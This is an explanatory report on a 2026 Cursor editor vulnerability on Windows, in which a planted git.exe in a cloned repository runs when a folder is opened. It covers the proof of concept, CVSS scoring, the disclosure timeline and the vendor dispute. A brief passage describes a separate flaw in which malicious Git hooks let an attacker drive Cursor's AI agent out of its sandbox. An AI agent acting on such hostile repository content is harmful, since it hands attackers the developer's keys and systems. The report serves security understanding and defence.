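# Mindgard's July 2026 disclosure of an unpatched vulnerability in Cursor

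## What happened, and who are Cursor and Mindgard?

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere. On December 15, 2025, the AI security firm Mindgard privately reported that the Windows version could run a program planted in a project folder, without asking, when a developer opened the folder. Mindgard published full details in *Cursor 0day* on July 14, 2026, when it knew of no fix. In an August 2026 update to Cursor's public statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, the company announced a fix that stops a planted program from running when a user opens the folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

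Mindgard and Cursor agree on the basic facts but disagree about who was responsible. HackerOne, which handles Cursor's vulnerability reports, reproduced the behavior in January 2026, and Cursor's statement did not deny it. Mindgard treated it as a serious defect that Cursor had left unfixed for months. Cursor replied that customers decide which folders they open in the editor, but admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner."

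### Cursor and its owners

Four MIT students founded Anysphere in 2022. The company trades under the name of its main product, Cursor, an editor in which developers read, write and test code. Cursor is a fork, or separately developed copy, of Microsoft's widely used editor VS Code. According to Cursor's *VS Code Migration* documentation page, it is "based upon the VS Code codebase." Developers who switch from VS Code can carry over their extensions, themes, settings and keyboard shortcuts with one click, and will probably expect the same things to happen when they open a folder.

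Anysphere added the AI features. Language models suggest code as the developer types, answer questions about a project, and increasingly take on whole tasks as agents. Cursor has described its history as a move from "completing the next few lines of code" to "building AI teammates." These features played no part in the flaw. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site that questioned both companies, pointed out that the attack needed only an open folder, not an AI model or an agent.

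Mindgard said Cursor had more than 7 million active users, including more than 1 million who used it daily and more than 1 million who paid, and over 50,000 companies as customers. These totals include Mac and Linux users, whom the flaw did not affect. Mindgard gave no separate count for Windows, and nobody outside Cursor can say how many users were exposed.

The company was also being sold. In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. In June it went ahead with the purchase, for $60 billion, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor announced on August 14 that the sale was complete, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that it had closed on the schedule SpaceX set out in June. Anysphere was therefore still independent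 when Mindgard published, although the sale had been agreed. SpaceX has since renamed Cursor to Grok Build, as Ehsan (2026) reported on December 1 in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The disclosure and the official vulnerability record both use the old name.

### Repositories and what a planted program can reach

A repository is a project's files together with the history of changes to them. A program called Git keeps that history, and editors run Git in the background to show, for instance, which lines have changed since yesterday. Many repositories are hosted on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish one. Cloning a repository means downloading a copy of its files and their entire history, as Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* explains in an account of a different Cursor flaw. The downloaded folder becomes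 the workspace when the developer opens it in an editor.

A developer who maintains a bakery's website might want to add a calendar for cake orders. She finds a stranger's free calendar on GitHub, clones it, and opens the folder in her editor to check the code before deciding whether to use it. She has not run it. Reading a stranger's code before running it is a sensible precaution, and developers do it constantly to learn how a library works, check a colleague's bug report, or review a volunteer's contribution. As The Hacker News pointed out, the attack is less difficult than it may seem, because it requires a file on the victim's disk and cloning a repository puts one there.

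If the calendar's folder holds a planted program and the editor starts it, the program runs "as the user," because Windows generally gives a program the rights of the account that launched it. It needs no administrator password and can read and change whatever the developer can, including, according to The Hacker News, source code, SSH keys and cloud tokens. An SSH key is a small file that lets its holder log in to a server without a password. A cloud token gives similar access to rented computing services, where a company may keep its customer database or live website. The bakery's own files might be worth little to a thief, but the keys on the same laptop could give the thief access to the systems of every other client the developer works for. A copied key keeps working until someone cancels it, even after she has closed the editor and deleted the calendar.

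This outcome is called arbitrary code execution, which means an attacker can run a program of their choice on someone else's computer. Mindgard showed it with a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that a vulnerability is real. The planted program was a copy of the Windows Calculator. When it opens by itself, anyone watching can see that other software could have run instead.

### Zero-days, records and advisories

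The title of Mindgard's post uses the term "zero-day" (or "0day"), which means a vulnerability that has no fix when it becomes known or when someone uses it. News reports often apply the term to attacks already under way, but a flaw can be a zero-day without having been exploited. Here it meant that the flaw had become public while Mindgard knew of no fix. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to attack Cursor's customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds a note on exploitation to many vulnerability records, marked this one "poc," for proof of concept, on July 17. That is a lower rating than it gives flaws under active attack. The rating can reflect only what has been discovered, and a victim might not notice a program that quietly copied a few keys.

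The "no fix" part of the definition later became less certain. Two weeks after the disclosure, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published, and other press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson who gave the date as July 13. If that is right, the label was already a day out of date at disclosure for anyone who had the patched version. Mindgard had seen no sign of a fix, and Cursor's first public statement, on July 15, did not mention one.

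CISA's note sits in a CVE record. CVE is the public numbering system for vulnerabilities, and it exists so that a vendor, a customer and a journalist can be sure they mean the same flaw. This one is CVE-2026-63093. The security company VulnCheck assigned the number and published the record on July 17, three days after the disclosure, as VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), with Anysphere as the vendor and Mindgard as the finder. ("RCE" is remote code execution, meaning that the attacker can be somewhere else entirely.)

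A record usually also includes a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. This flaw scores 8.7 under the newer version of the scale and 8.8 under the older one, both of which are in use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, repeats both scores and the rating "high," one step below "critical." The scores reflect how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not how many people have the software or how likely they are to be attacked.

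A security advisory is a notice, usually from the vendor, that names a flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. VulnCheck, an outside company, issued one for this flaw that listed Cursor 3.2.16 and all earlier versions as affected, but a vendor is better placed to know what it changed and when. The Hacker News reviewed all 33 advisories that Cursor had published by July 15 and found none on the flaw.

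One customer wrote on Cursor's forum, in a thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, that their security team had paused the use of Cursor when the news broke. The team wanted a statement from Cursor before lifting the pause, but the customer could find only press articles, which most companies will not accept as proof of a fix in a security review. Cursor later confirmed in the thread that it had changed the editor's behavior, and called the complaint about its communication "fair feedback."

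Many companies take private reports of security flaws through a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. Cursor ran its program privately on HackerOne, so researchers needed an invitation to take part. The scope defines which reports the company has promised to consider for payment. A flaw outside it can still be real and dangerous, and much of the later dispute arose because Cursor ruled Mindgard's report out of scope.

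Researchers who report a vulnerability privately usually expect to publish it eventually. Under coordinated disclosure, they wait for a fix or an agreed deadline. Full disclosure means publishing all the details whether or not a fix exists. Mindgard says it prefers coordinated disclosure, and it called full disclosure "the nuclear option."

### Mindgard, Peter Garraghan and Aaron Portnoy

Researchers at Lancaster University in England founded Mindgard in 2022 to turn their work on attacks against AI systems into a business, and it now has headquarters in Boston and London, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026). Customers pay Mindgard to attack their AI models, agents and applications before someone else does, which it calls "offensive security testing." It also sells software that monitors AI systems while they run.

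Most accounts name Peter Garraghan as Mindgard's founder, though the company also lists Steve Street as a co-founder. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and directs research at its Secure AI Security Laboratory. In October 2025, two months before reporting the vulnerability to Cursor, Mindgard hired James Brear, a veteran of several security companies, as chief executive, and Garraghan became chief science officer. He answered questions from The Hacker News about what the firm had tested and when.

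Aaron Portnoy, who wrote the disclosure, joined Mindgard in 2025 as head of research after about twenty years of finding flaws in software. He previously ran the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports from independent researchers, and designed and judged the first six Pwn2Own contests, where competitors win prizes for using zero-days to break into products. Much of this comes from Mindgard's own publicity, but InternetNews' *Exodus Intel Emerges from Stealth* (2012) independently described him as the manager of the Zero Day Initiative's research team until that year. He left to help found Exodus Intelligence, which also paid researchers for new flaws and sold a feed of information about them. An undated speaker page from the AI Accelerator Institute lists him as Mindgard's chief product officer.

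In 2021, Portnoy was working for Randori, a company that tested its customers' defenses with real zero-days and therefore delayed publishing them. In The Daily Swig's *‘We don’t have the luxury of starting over’, offensive security specialist warns*, an interview from that year, he called the timing of disclosure "a double-edged sword" because a researcher has to protect users without handing attackers a new tool. He thought many bug bounties amounted to "glorified quality assurance" for one company's website, and that a bounty on a product with a large installed base would be worth far more. He also warned vendors against making a bounty their only defense.

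Mindgard gains from attention, which matters when weighing its account. Its disclosure includes a passage on the growing need for "specialized AI security testing tools," which the firm sells. On August 12, 2026, four weeks after publication, Mindgard (2026) announced that it had raised $30 million from investors. In the announcement, it claimed more than 150 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and listed the Cursor zero-day as its first example. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* also mentioned "front page headlines" for the firm's findings in Cursor and two other products. Investors usually take longer than four weeks to settle a deal of that size, so the disclosure probably did not bring in the money by itself, but the company used it as advertising.

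Mindgard's commercial motive is a reason to read its harsher remarks with some care, including its suggestion that Cursor may have put the SpaceX sale ahead of its users' safety. It is much less of a reason to doubt that the flaw is real. HackerOne reproduced the flaw, and Cursor changed its software instead of disputing the report, though it had a strong incentive to dispute a false one.

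## What was the flaw, and how serious was it?

Cursor starts Git soon after a project opens. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If the top level of that folder held a file named git.exe, Git's usual name on Windows, Cursor ran it without warning the user or asking for approval. According to Mindgard, Cursor then ran the file repeatedly while the project stayed open.

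### Why a file's name was enough

A program can start another program by giving either its full path, meaning the file's exact location on the disk, or only its name. Programmers often use the name alone because people install Git in different places. The operating system then searches a list of folders in a fixed order and runs the first file with that name. It does not check who made the file or whether it does what its name suggests.

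That is safe as long as strangers cannot put files in any folder on the list. The folders where Windows keeps its own programs are usually safe because changing them requires administrator rights, but a cloned repository is not, because its publisher chose every file in it. Security specialists call this weakness an untrusted search path and an attack on it binary planting ("binary" here means a ready-to-run program file). VulnCheck filed the Cursor flaw under CWE-426, the entry for this weakness in a public catalog of software weaknesses.

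If the bakery developer's free calendar came with a planted file, her laptop would have two programs called git.exe, the real Git she installed herself and the planted one in the calendar's folder. Cursor would run the planted one if its search reached that folder first. She would be exposed even if her copy of Git were up to date, because the flaw wasn't in Git.

Programmers have known for years that they can prevent this flaw by looking for helper programs only in trusted places and starting them by their full path. Microsoft's Git Credential Manager Core, which handles logins for Git, needed a fix for the same weakness in 2020.

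### The Calculator demonstration

To demonstrate the flaw, Mindgard renamed Calculator to git.exe, put it at the top level of a test repository and opened the repository in Cursor, and Calculator started. The researcher left the project open and untouched, and more Calculator windows appeared. Mindgard's screenshot shows several on the desktop.

In a real attack, Cursor would keep restarting the planted program until the developer closed the project, even if the program crashed or she shut it down. Neither Mindgard nor VulnCheck states how long the editor waited between attempts.

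Mindgard also published an entry from Process Monitor, a Microsoft tool that records what programs do on a Windows computer. It shows Cursor starting the git.exe in the test repository and asking it for the location of the repository's top folder. The Hacker News identified this as the same check Microsoft describes in its VS Code documentation. Cursor ran the planted file as if it were Git during ordinary start-up work. The request had no effect on Calculator, which opened as usual.

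The entry lists Cursor as the program that started the file, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that someone had double-clicked it. The entry does not record the search that came before, so it does not show why Cursor ran that copy of Git instead of the real one.

The editor's own code started the program and no AI model took part, so the attack did not involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Many AI coding tools ask the user before an agent runs something, but that would not have stopped this attack because no agent was running the program. Careful instructions to the model would not have stopped it either.

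AI may still have affected how often developers were exposed. The Hacker News noted that agents, as well as people, now clone repositories all day. An agent that fetches a stranger's project can leave it on the disk, where someone may open it later.

### What remains uncertain about the cause

Mindgard established that Cursor ran the planted file, but not how the search for Git went wrong. Cursor's own code might have checked the workspace for a copy of Git, or Cursor might have given Windows the bare name "git" and let Windows search for it. The Hacker News asked Garraghan which it was.

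Garraghan thought the second explanation was more likely. The log pointed to CreateProcess, the standard Windows function for starting a program. When a program gives that function a name without a path, Windows searches the working directory, the folder the program is currently operating in, which could be the open project. Garraghan was reasoning from how Windows normally behaves, and Mindgard had not verified that this happened in Cursor.

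Cursor's later description of its fix supports Garraghan's account. Cursor staff told a customer on the company's forum that Windows "no longer performs executable discovery in the opened folder," which suggests that it used to. They also confirmed that the company had changed how the editor finds Git, rather than just adding a warning around the old method. But according to Cursor's August update, the editor now also rejects any copy of Git in the working directory or the folders above it. That check would block a planted file under either explanation, so Garraghan's account is probable but unconfirmed.

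The effect on a victim is the same under both explanations, but they imply different mistakes by Cursor's programmers. Deliberately searching a stranger's folder for programs would be a strange design choice, whereas leaving the search to Windows is a common oversight that a reviewer could easily miss.

Garraghan was more confident about where the behavior came from. He told The Hacker News that VS Code does not do this and that Cursor introduced it after making its own copy of Microsoft's editor. If he is right, Cursor could not blame inherited code. He did not say when Cursor made the change, and Mindgard's disclosure does not compare the two editors.

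*Project Pitfall* (Kupchik, 2026), from the security company Lumia Security, shows that such comparisons can be complicated. Kupchik set up a folder on his own computer as a tripwire and watched which AI coding tools tried to start programs by name alone. Cursor and VS Code both did. He traced one of these lookups to VS Code's Python extension, which had gained it in 2024, and concluded that Cursor had probably inherited it. He no longer saw that lookup in later observations, which fits a change that VS Code's developers made in May 2026.

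Kupchik's finding is consistent with Garraghan's. It concerned a different helper program, and the attacker would have to get a file into one of the folders on the PATH, the list that Windows searches for programs. Someone who can do that usually has some access to the machine already, or has to trick the user or an AI agent into helping. In Mindgard's case, the file arrived with the repository. Still, Kupchik showed that Cursor's practice of starting programs by name came at least partly from VS Code. Garraghan's claim about the Git lookup would be stronger with a published test of both editors on the same repository.

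### Which versions had the flaw?

Mindgard's last dated test was on April 30, 2026, with Cursor 3.2.16. The firm published almost eleven weeks later, on July 14. Cursor released new versions often, and by then the current one was 3.11, which had come out four days earlier. (3.11 is nine steps after 3.2, since version numbers are not decimals.)

The disclosure reported the flaw in "the latest tested version of Cursor", which a hurried reader could take to mean the latest version. The version number, 3.2.16, appeared further down, next to the log. When The Hacker News asked, Garraghan confirmed that he meant 3.2.16 and that Mindgard had checked nothing newer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gave a different account in an AI-assisted note, but Garraghan's answer is better evidence because he was speaking for the firm that ran the tests.

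Mindgard was also imprecise about how many versions Cursor had released in the meantime. Its disclosure gives the number as "197+ new versions" in one place and "more than 70 versions" in another. The two figures may count different things, for example all builds and only the larger releases, but Mindgard did not explain the difference. Neither figure shows how many versions the firm tested.

Even so, the flaw probably lasted well beyond 3.2.16, and the best evidence comes from Cursor. Just after the disclosure, a Cursor spokesperson told the security news site Dark Reading that "we are addressing this," as quoted in It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Cursor would be unlikely to say that about a flaw it had removed in the spring. Its public statement of July 15 also described the issue in the present tense. A spokesperson later claimed that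 the flaw was fixed on July 13, which implies that it was there until then. No published test shows the flaw in 3.11, but if Mindgard's evidence had been out of date, Cursor would have had every reason to say so, and it did not.

The public databases have the same gap as the testing. VulnCheck's CVE record names only version 3.2.16, while its advisory also covers every earlier version. The US national vulnerability database uses the wider range too, according to a copy kept by the security company Intruder. None of them specifically lists the releases between 3.2.16 and 3.13.25, the version that Cursor told its users to install. Many companies use automated scanners that compare installed software with these databases. A scanner that relied on the US database's range would not flag a laptop running Cursor 3.11, even though the flaw was probably still there when that version came out.

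The range of affected versions may start too early. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-63093*, an entry in another public database, lists affected versions as far back as 0.50. Mindgard found the flaw in December 2025 and has not published tests of versions that old. Garraghan believes Cursor added the behavior after copying VS Code. If so, some early releases may never have had it.

### "High" or "critical"?

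VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3.1. Both scores are rated "high" on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0. Mindgard referred to "critical impact" in its disclosure and to a "critical zero-day" in a follow-up, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. The difference depends almost entirely on whether opening a folder counts as a user action.

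Under version 3.1, the score for a flaw like this one is the sum of two numbers, the first of which measures the damage. VulnCheck gave the highest rating to all three kinds of harm in the formula (exposing data, altering it and making the system unusable), so the first number is 5.9, its maximum for this type of flaw. VulnCheck and Mindgard therefore agree about how bad a successful attack would be.

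The second number measures how easy the attack is. The formula multiplies a constant by a value for each condition:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.8

The values after the constant stand for an attack that comes over a network, is not complex, needs no account on the victim's computer, and requires some action by a user. Before rounding, the two numbers add up to 8.71, and the rules always round up, which gives 8.8. If VulnCheck had decided the attack needed no user action, the last value would have been 0.85 instead of 0.62, and the total would have been 9.8, well into the "critical" range. The same change under version 4.0 would have raised the score from 8.7 to 9.3.

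Mindgard says the flaw requires "no user interaction" because the developer never clicks on the planted file, approves anything or sees a warning. VulnCheck's description of the flaw also says "without any user interaction," but its scores assume that some interaction is needed. The two are consistent if the description covers only what happens after the folder is open and the scores also count opening it. For its CVSS 4.0 score, VulnCheck chose "passive" interaction, the category for cases where a user does something ordinary and does not have to override a protection.

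The scoring rules support VulnCheck's position here. Mindgard also called the flaw "zero-click," a term that security researchers usually reserve for attacks that require no action by the victim, such as a text message that takes over a phone on arrival. A Cursor user had to get a folder and open it. But Mindgard is right that the user had no reason to think opening a folder would run a program.

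A lower score is also defensible. VulnCheck classed the attack as coming over a network because the repository can come from anywhere on the internet, but CVSS guidance generally treats an attack as "local" when it works by getting someone to open a malicious file on their own computer. Classing it as local would lower the version 3.1 score to 7.8, which is still "High", so that rating is fair.

Other databases repeat VulnCheck's scores without independently confirming them. Cursor has not given its own severity rating in its statement or forum replies about the flaw.

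### Evidence of attacks

In its note on the flaw, CISA recorded a proof of concept but no attacks. It marked the flaw as not "automatable," meaning that an attacker could not reliably run the whole attack against many targets without help from the victims. An attacker could publish many poisoned repositories, but each victim would still have to choose one and open it. CISA rated the technical impact "total," the higher of its two levels, because a successful attacker could make the computer run anything the user could.

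CISA added these ratings about 45 minutes after VulnCheck published the record on July 17. They are a quick early assessment, and CISA had not changed its part of the record when VulnCheck updated its own on July 28.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also indicated a low risk of attacks. It uses data about past attacks to estimate the chance that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Shodan's entry listed an EPSS score of 0.006 for this flaw, or about 0.6 percent, which was a little below the middle of all scored vulnerabilities.

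These signs are only mildly reassuring. The security industry learns much of what it knows about attacks by watching servers and network traffic, where a criminal scanning the internet for weak machines leaves obvious traces. A program planted on one developer's laptop leaves far fewer. The public also didn't know about the flaw until July 14, so few defenders would have known to look for it before then.

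### Cursor's "narrow preconditions"

In its July 15 statement, Cursor argued that "the practical risk is limited by narrow preconditions." The flaw affected only Windows, and the user had to open a repository or other folder that already contained a malicious program named exactly git.exe at its top level.

These conditions are accurate, but most of them would not hinder an attacker. Whoever prepares a malicious repository chooses the file names and locations, so they can easily meet the requirement for an exact name and location. Those details are more useful to defenders, who know precisely what to look for. The restriction to Windows does limit the attack, since it excludes Cursor users on Mac and Linux.

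The remaining condition is that the file must already be on the victim's disk. Cloning a repository puts it there, as The Hacker News pointed out, so the attacker needs no earlier access to the machine. Mindgard added in its follow-up that developers open unfamiliar repositories every day. In some other attacks, getting the file onto the disk is the hard part, and a vendor can reasonably reply that an intruder who can place programs on a computer has already compromised it.

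Cursor's case is stronger on how often this would happen in practice. The attacker has to attract a victim to the repository, and a program file in the top folder of a small web project looks odd to anyone who reads the file list on GitHub before cloning. Many developers work only on their employer's code, where a planted file would have to get past colleagues first. People who clone a stranger's project often go on to run it, and the flaw added little danger for them because a malicious author could have hidden harmful code in the project itself.

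That last argument doesn't account for people who inspect code before running it. The bakery developer opened the calendar's folder to decide whether she could trust it, but the flaw would have let the planted program start before she had read any of the code. Cursor's optional Workspace Trust setting was meant for users in her position, but Mindgard had not tested it against this flaw when it published. The risk therefore varied widely among customers. A company whose staff used Macs and opened only their own code faced almost none, while a Windows user who reviewed strangers' contributions to a popular free project could meet Cursor's conditions several times a day.

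## What happened in the seven months before publication?

Mindgard published the flaw 211 days after reporting it to Cursor on December 15, 2025. It spent the first month trying to get an answer from anyone at Cursor. HackerOne then checked the report and passed it on within five days. Mindgard heard nothing more from Cursor after that. Most of what is known about this period comes from the timeline at the end of Mindgard's disclosure.

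### A month without a reply

Mindgard sent its report to the address in Cursor's security.txt, a file that many companies keep on their websites to tell researchers where to report flaws. Three days later it had no confirmation that the message had arrived, so it wrote again.

The timeline then has a 26-day gap, which included Christmas and New Year. On January 13, 2026, Mindgard posted on LinkedIn asking for a contact at Cursor, and someone mentioned Cursor's chief information security officer (CISO) in the comments. On January 15, the CISO replied to the original email thread, explained that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the private bug bounty program on HackerOne, and sent the invitation manually.

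Cursor promises on its *Security* page to "acknowledge vulnerability reports within 5 business days." Mindgard should therefore have heard back about its December 15 report by December 22. It waited 31 days, or 21 business days excluding two public holidays. The page is undated, so Cursor may have added the promise later, but a month is still a long time to wait for an acknowledgment.

A broken automation is a believable excuse for not sending invitations, since nobody may notice when they stop, but it is less convincing for the second email, which a person reading the mailbox would probably have seen. Cursor has not said publicly whether the same failure affected other researchers.

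### Closed, then reopened

Mindgard submitted the report through HackerOne on January 15. The report was closed the next day as "Informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report that same day. On January 20, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had received the details.

Companies can pay HackerOne to sort incoming reports before their own staff look at them, a job called triage. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes the current process. An AI system reviews each new report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes, and estimates whether it is valid and how serious it is. If the system is confident enough, it can close the report itself. Otherwise, a human analyst closes the report or sends it to colleagues for a fuller check. If those colleagues find it valid, they write the customer a summary with steps to reproduce the problem, and suggest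 a severity and a payment.

Mindgard does not say who closed its report on January 16. It could have been an analyst, someone at Cursor, or HackerOne's AI system, if HackerOne was already using it to close reports. The reviewer probably compared the report with Cursor's scope rules without testing the flaw, since Mindgard's timeline mentions a successful reproduction only after the objection.

The "Informative" closure did not mean that Mindgard was wrong about what Cursor did with the planted file. HackerOne's *Report States* defines "Informative" as a label for reports that contain valid information but require no action. Companies often use it for submissions outside their scope or for risks they have decided to accept. Reports that don't contain a valid, reproducible issue are labeled "Not Applicable" instead. A researcher loses five reputation points for that label and none for "Informative."

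Cursor also applied the "informative" label to a flaw that it fixed. On July 20, 2026, six days after Mindgard's disclosure, Manifold Security reported that Cursor's command-line agent could run a repository's commands before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor released a fix in three days and closed the report as informative six days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026). It published no advisory. Manifold said Cursor chose the label partly because a victim would have to clone or open an attacker's repository, which was also true of the flaw Mindgard disclosed.

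### Who could decide what?

HackerOne could confirm that the flaw was real and recommend a severity, but only Cursor could change the software. Cursor also decided the final severity and any payment.

HackerOne normally gives a validated report one of two labels. "Pending Program Review" means the customer still has to assess the report and may change the outcome. "Triaged" means the customer's team will fix the flaw, on a schedule that depends on its severity. Mindgard has not said which label its reopened report received, so it is unclear whether Cursor planned to fix the flaw or still had to decide.

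HackerOne also had limited power over a customer that stopped answering. Under HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* rules, a researcher can ask the company to step in after as little as a week without an update. HackerOne then emails the customer's security team and asks it to do its best to resolve the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne staff can escalate the complaint and contact everyone involved. The rules do not mention any way to force a customer to fix a flaw.

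Mindgard says it escalated the matter through HackerOne without success, but its timeline doesn't mention a formal request for mediation. It may not have been eligible to make one, because HackerOne accepts these requests only from researchers with a positive "signal," a score based on their earlier reports. Mindgard has not said what its score was.

### February to July

In its guide for researchers, HackerOne estimates that a customer's review takes about 4 to 10 days after validation. By that estimate, Mindgard could have expected a decision by the end of January.

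Mindgard asked for updates on February 16 and March 3, and neither request got a response. On March 17 it wrote directly to the CISO. The next day, HackerOne told Mindgard that it had contacted Cursor. Mindgard asked again on April 1, and HackerOne confirmed it had no update from Cursor.

The timeline lists no further contact for two months, although Mindgard tested the flaw again on April 30. On June 1 Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and two days later HackerOne sent guidance on disclosure. Mindgard published on July 14, which was 43 days after it gave notice and 175 days after HackerOne confirmed delivery. July 14 was also 180 days after the HackerOne submission, the waiting period for a last-resort disclosure in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*.

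Mindgard gave its June notice to HackerOne, and the timeline does not show whether Cursor received it. If HackerOne didn't pass it on, the disclosure may have surprised the people at Cursor who could have fixed the flaw. They had already had the report for months, but companies often make time for a neglected problem once they know it is about to become public.

Meanwhile, Cursor kept releasing new versions. Mindgard's follow-up post mentions "nearly two hundred" releases, which suggests that Mindgard stands by the higher of its two counts, 197 rather than 70. The higher count would be almost one release a day, and the lower about one every three days. At either rate, Cursor had plenty of chances to include a fix.

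### How much has Cursor confirmed?

In its July 15 statement, Cursor confirmed the most important part of Mindgard's complaint, that it had not answered the researcher in good time, and took responsibility for this. It's FOSS reported that a spokesperson had earlier told Dark Reading the company would "get back to Mindgard accordingly," which implies that it had not yet done so.

Cursor's statement does not mention the failed automation or the individual requests for updates. The only source for those is Mindgard's disclosure, which summarizes the messages without reproducing them. The dates are probably right, because both companies should have copies of the emails and Cursor could easily have corrected a wrong date. In the press coverage, Ofonagoro dates the first report to December 14, but Mindgard's timeline lists it as December 15.

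Cursor has also not said when it decided that the report was out of scope. If it decided in January or February, its staff had assessed the flaw but never told Mindgard. If it decided only after the disclosure, the report had sat for almost six months without a decision. According to Mindgard's follow-up, Cursor acknowledged that it should have communicated its decision directly to Mindgard, which makes more sense if the decision came before the disclosure.

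### Cursor fixed another Git flaw in February

While Mindgard waited, Cursor fixed a different flaw involving Git. The security company Novee had found that a malicious repository could contain hidden scripts that Git runs automatically during certain tasks, and that Cursor's AI agent could trigger them during routine work. The fix was in version 2.5, and Cursor published an advisory on February 13, 2026. The Hacker News pointed out that Mindgard sent its first unanswered request for an update three days later.

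MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the official record of Novee's flaw, lists it as CVE-2026-26268 with a severity of 8.1. VulnCheck later gave Mindgard's flaw 8.8 on the same version of the scale. The comparison is rough because different organizations scored the two flaws, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013* (2026) gives Novee's a 9.9. Still, the scores don't suggest that Mindgard's report was too minor to deserve an answer.

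According to Hackread, Novee worked with Cursor's developers on the fix and published the details on April 28, more than ten weeks after the advisory. The delay gave users time to update before attackers could read how the flaw worked.

Cursor therefore had people who could fix a Git problem and warn customers. It published two more advisories on July 14, the day of Mindgard's disclosure. But it is unclear whether Cursor handled Novee's report faster than Mindgard's, because Hackread does not say when Novee first reported the flaw.

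Cursor may also have sorted the two reports differently because Novee's flaw defeated one of Cursor's security controls, while Mindgard had not shown that its flaw defeated any. Novee's flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox, which is meant to limit what Cursor's AI agent can do on a computer. It is hard for a company to call that kind of failure out of scope. Both attacks started with a stranger's repository, so that starting point alone did not stop Cursor from treating a report as a vulnerability.

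### Why did Cursor stop answering?

Seeking to explain the silence, Mindgard asked whether bug bounty programs were overloaded, whether AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos were adding to the load by finding more flaws, and whether the SpaceX deal had distracted Cursor from its users' safety. Mindgard had no inside knowledge and presented no evidence that any of these had affected how its report was handled.

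Bug bounty programs were under strain in 2026. AI Directory reported that, according to HackerOne, submissions rose 76 percent in the year to March, while the share that were real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25 percent. A program that used to get 100 reports a year, 25 of them real, would now get 176, 44 of them real, so it would have many more bad reports to reject and many more flaws to fix.

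Other bug bounty programs had more serious problems. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, received more than four times as many submissions over three weeks in March, most of them false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had stopped paying for reports in January because of what its creator called an "explosion in AI slop reports." The software company Nextcloud paused its program in April.

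In the fall, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its program for open-source software, Poireault (2026) wrote on October 5 in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Many of the automated submissions it received were invalid, and Google had warned of a surge as early as March, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

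People complained about slow handling of reports before the AI surge, too. In an older TechTarget article, Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses run bug bounties, said triage was getting slower and less accurate. Several researchers also described their experiences with HackerOne's triage and mediation.

The long delay in handling Mindgard's report came after triage, when the report was with Cursor. HackerOne had a bad start but reproduced the flaw within a day of receiving the report. Cursor's staff may have been overwhelmed by valid reports. Sophos, a security company with its own bug bounty, has written that faster discovery now tests a company's engineers as well as the people who sort its reports. Cursor has never offered that explanation, although it would have had good reason to, since the explanation is more sympathetic than most.

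The timing makes the SpaceX deal a weak explanation for Cursor's failure to respond. SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor in April 2026, after Cursor had missed the December emails and left Mindgard's requests unanswered in February and March. The deal may have distracted Cursor's managers in the spring. Private talks could have begun earlier, but Cursor was still able to deal with Novee's report in February.

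Cursor's statement suggests a simpler explanation, one that doesn't depend on a flood of submissions or a $60 billion sale. Someone at Cursor may have read the report and decided it was out of scope without telling Mindgard. That would fit the way Cursor later closed Manifold's report. It would also mean that nobody told HackerOne about the decision, since HackerOne still had no update for Mindgard on April 1.

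## Was Mindgard right to publish before a fix?

By July 2026 Mindgard had good grounds for going public, and three well-known disclosure policies would have let it do so months earlier. Its choice to release every detail at once is harder to defend, because it had skipped several milder steps. Mindgard explained its reasons in the disclosure, and they amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who used Cursor on Windows were exposed to a flaw they didn't know about.
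2. Cursor had stopped answering, and Mindgard saw no sign of a fix.
3. Keeping the flaw secret therefore protected nobody.
4. Users who knew about the flaw could act on the information.
5. So Mindgard should publish the full details.

There is good evidence that users were exposed and that Cursor had gone quiet. Cursor later admitted the silence, and the earliest date anyone has given for a fix is July 13, the day before publication. The claim that secrecy protected nobody is weaker, because secrecy protects users from attackers who would learn of the flaw only by reading about it, and Mindgard could not know how many there were.

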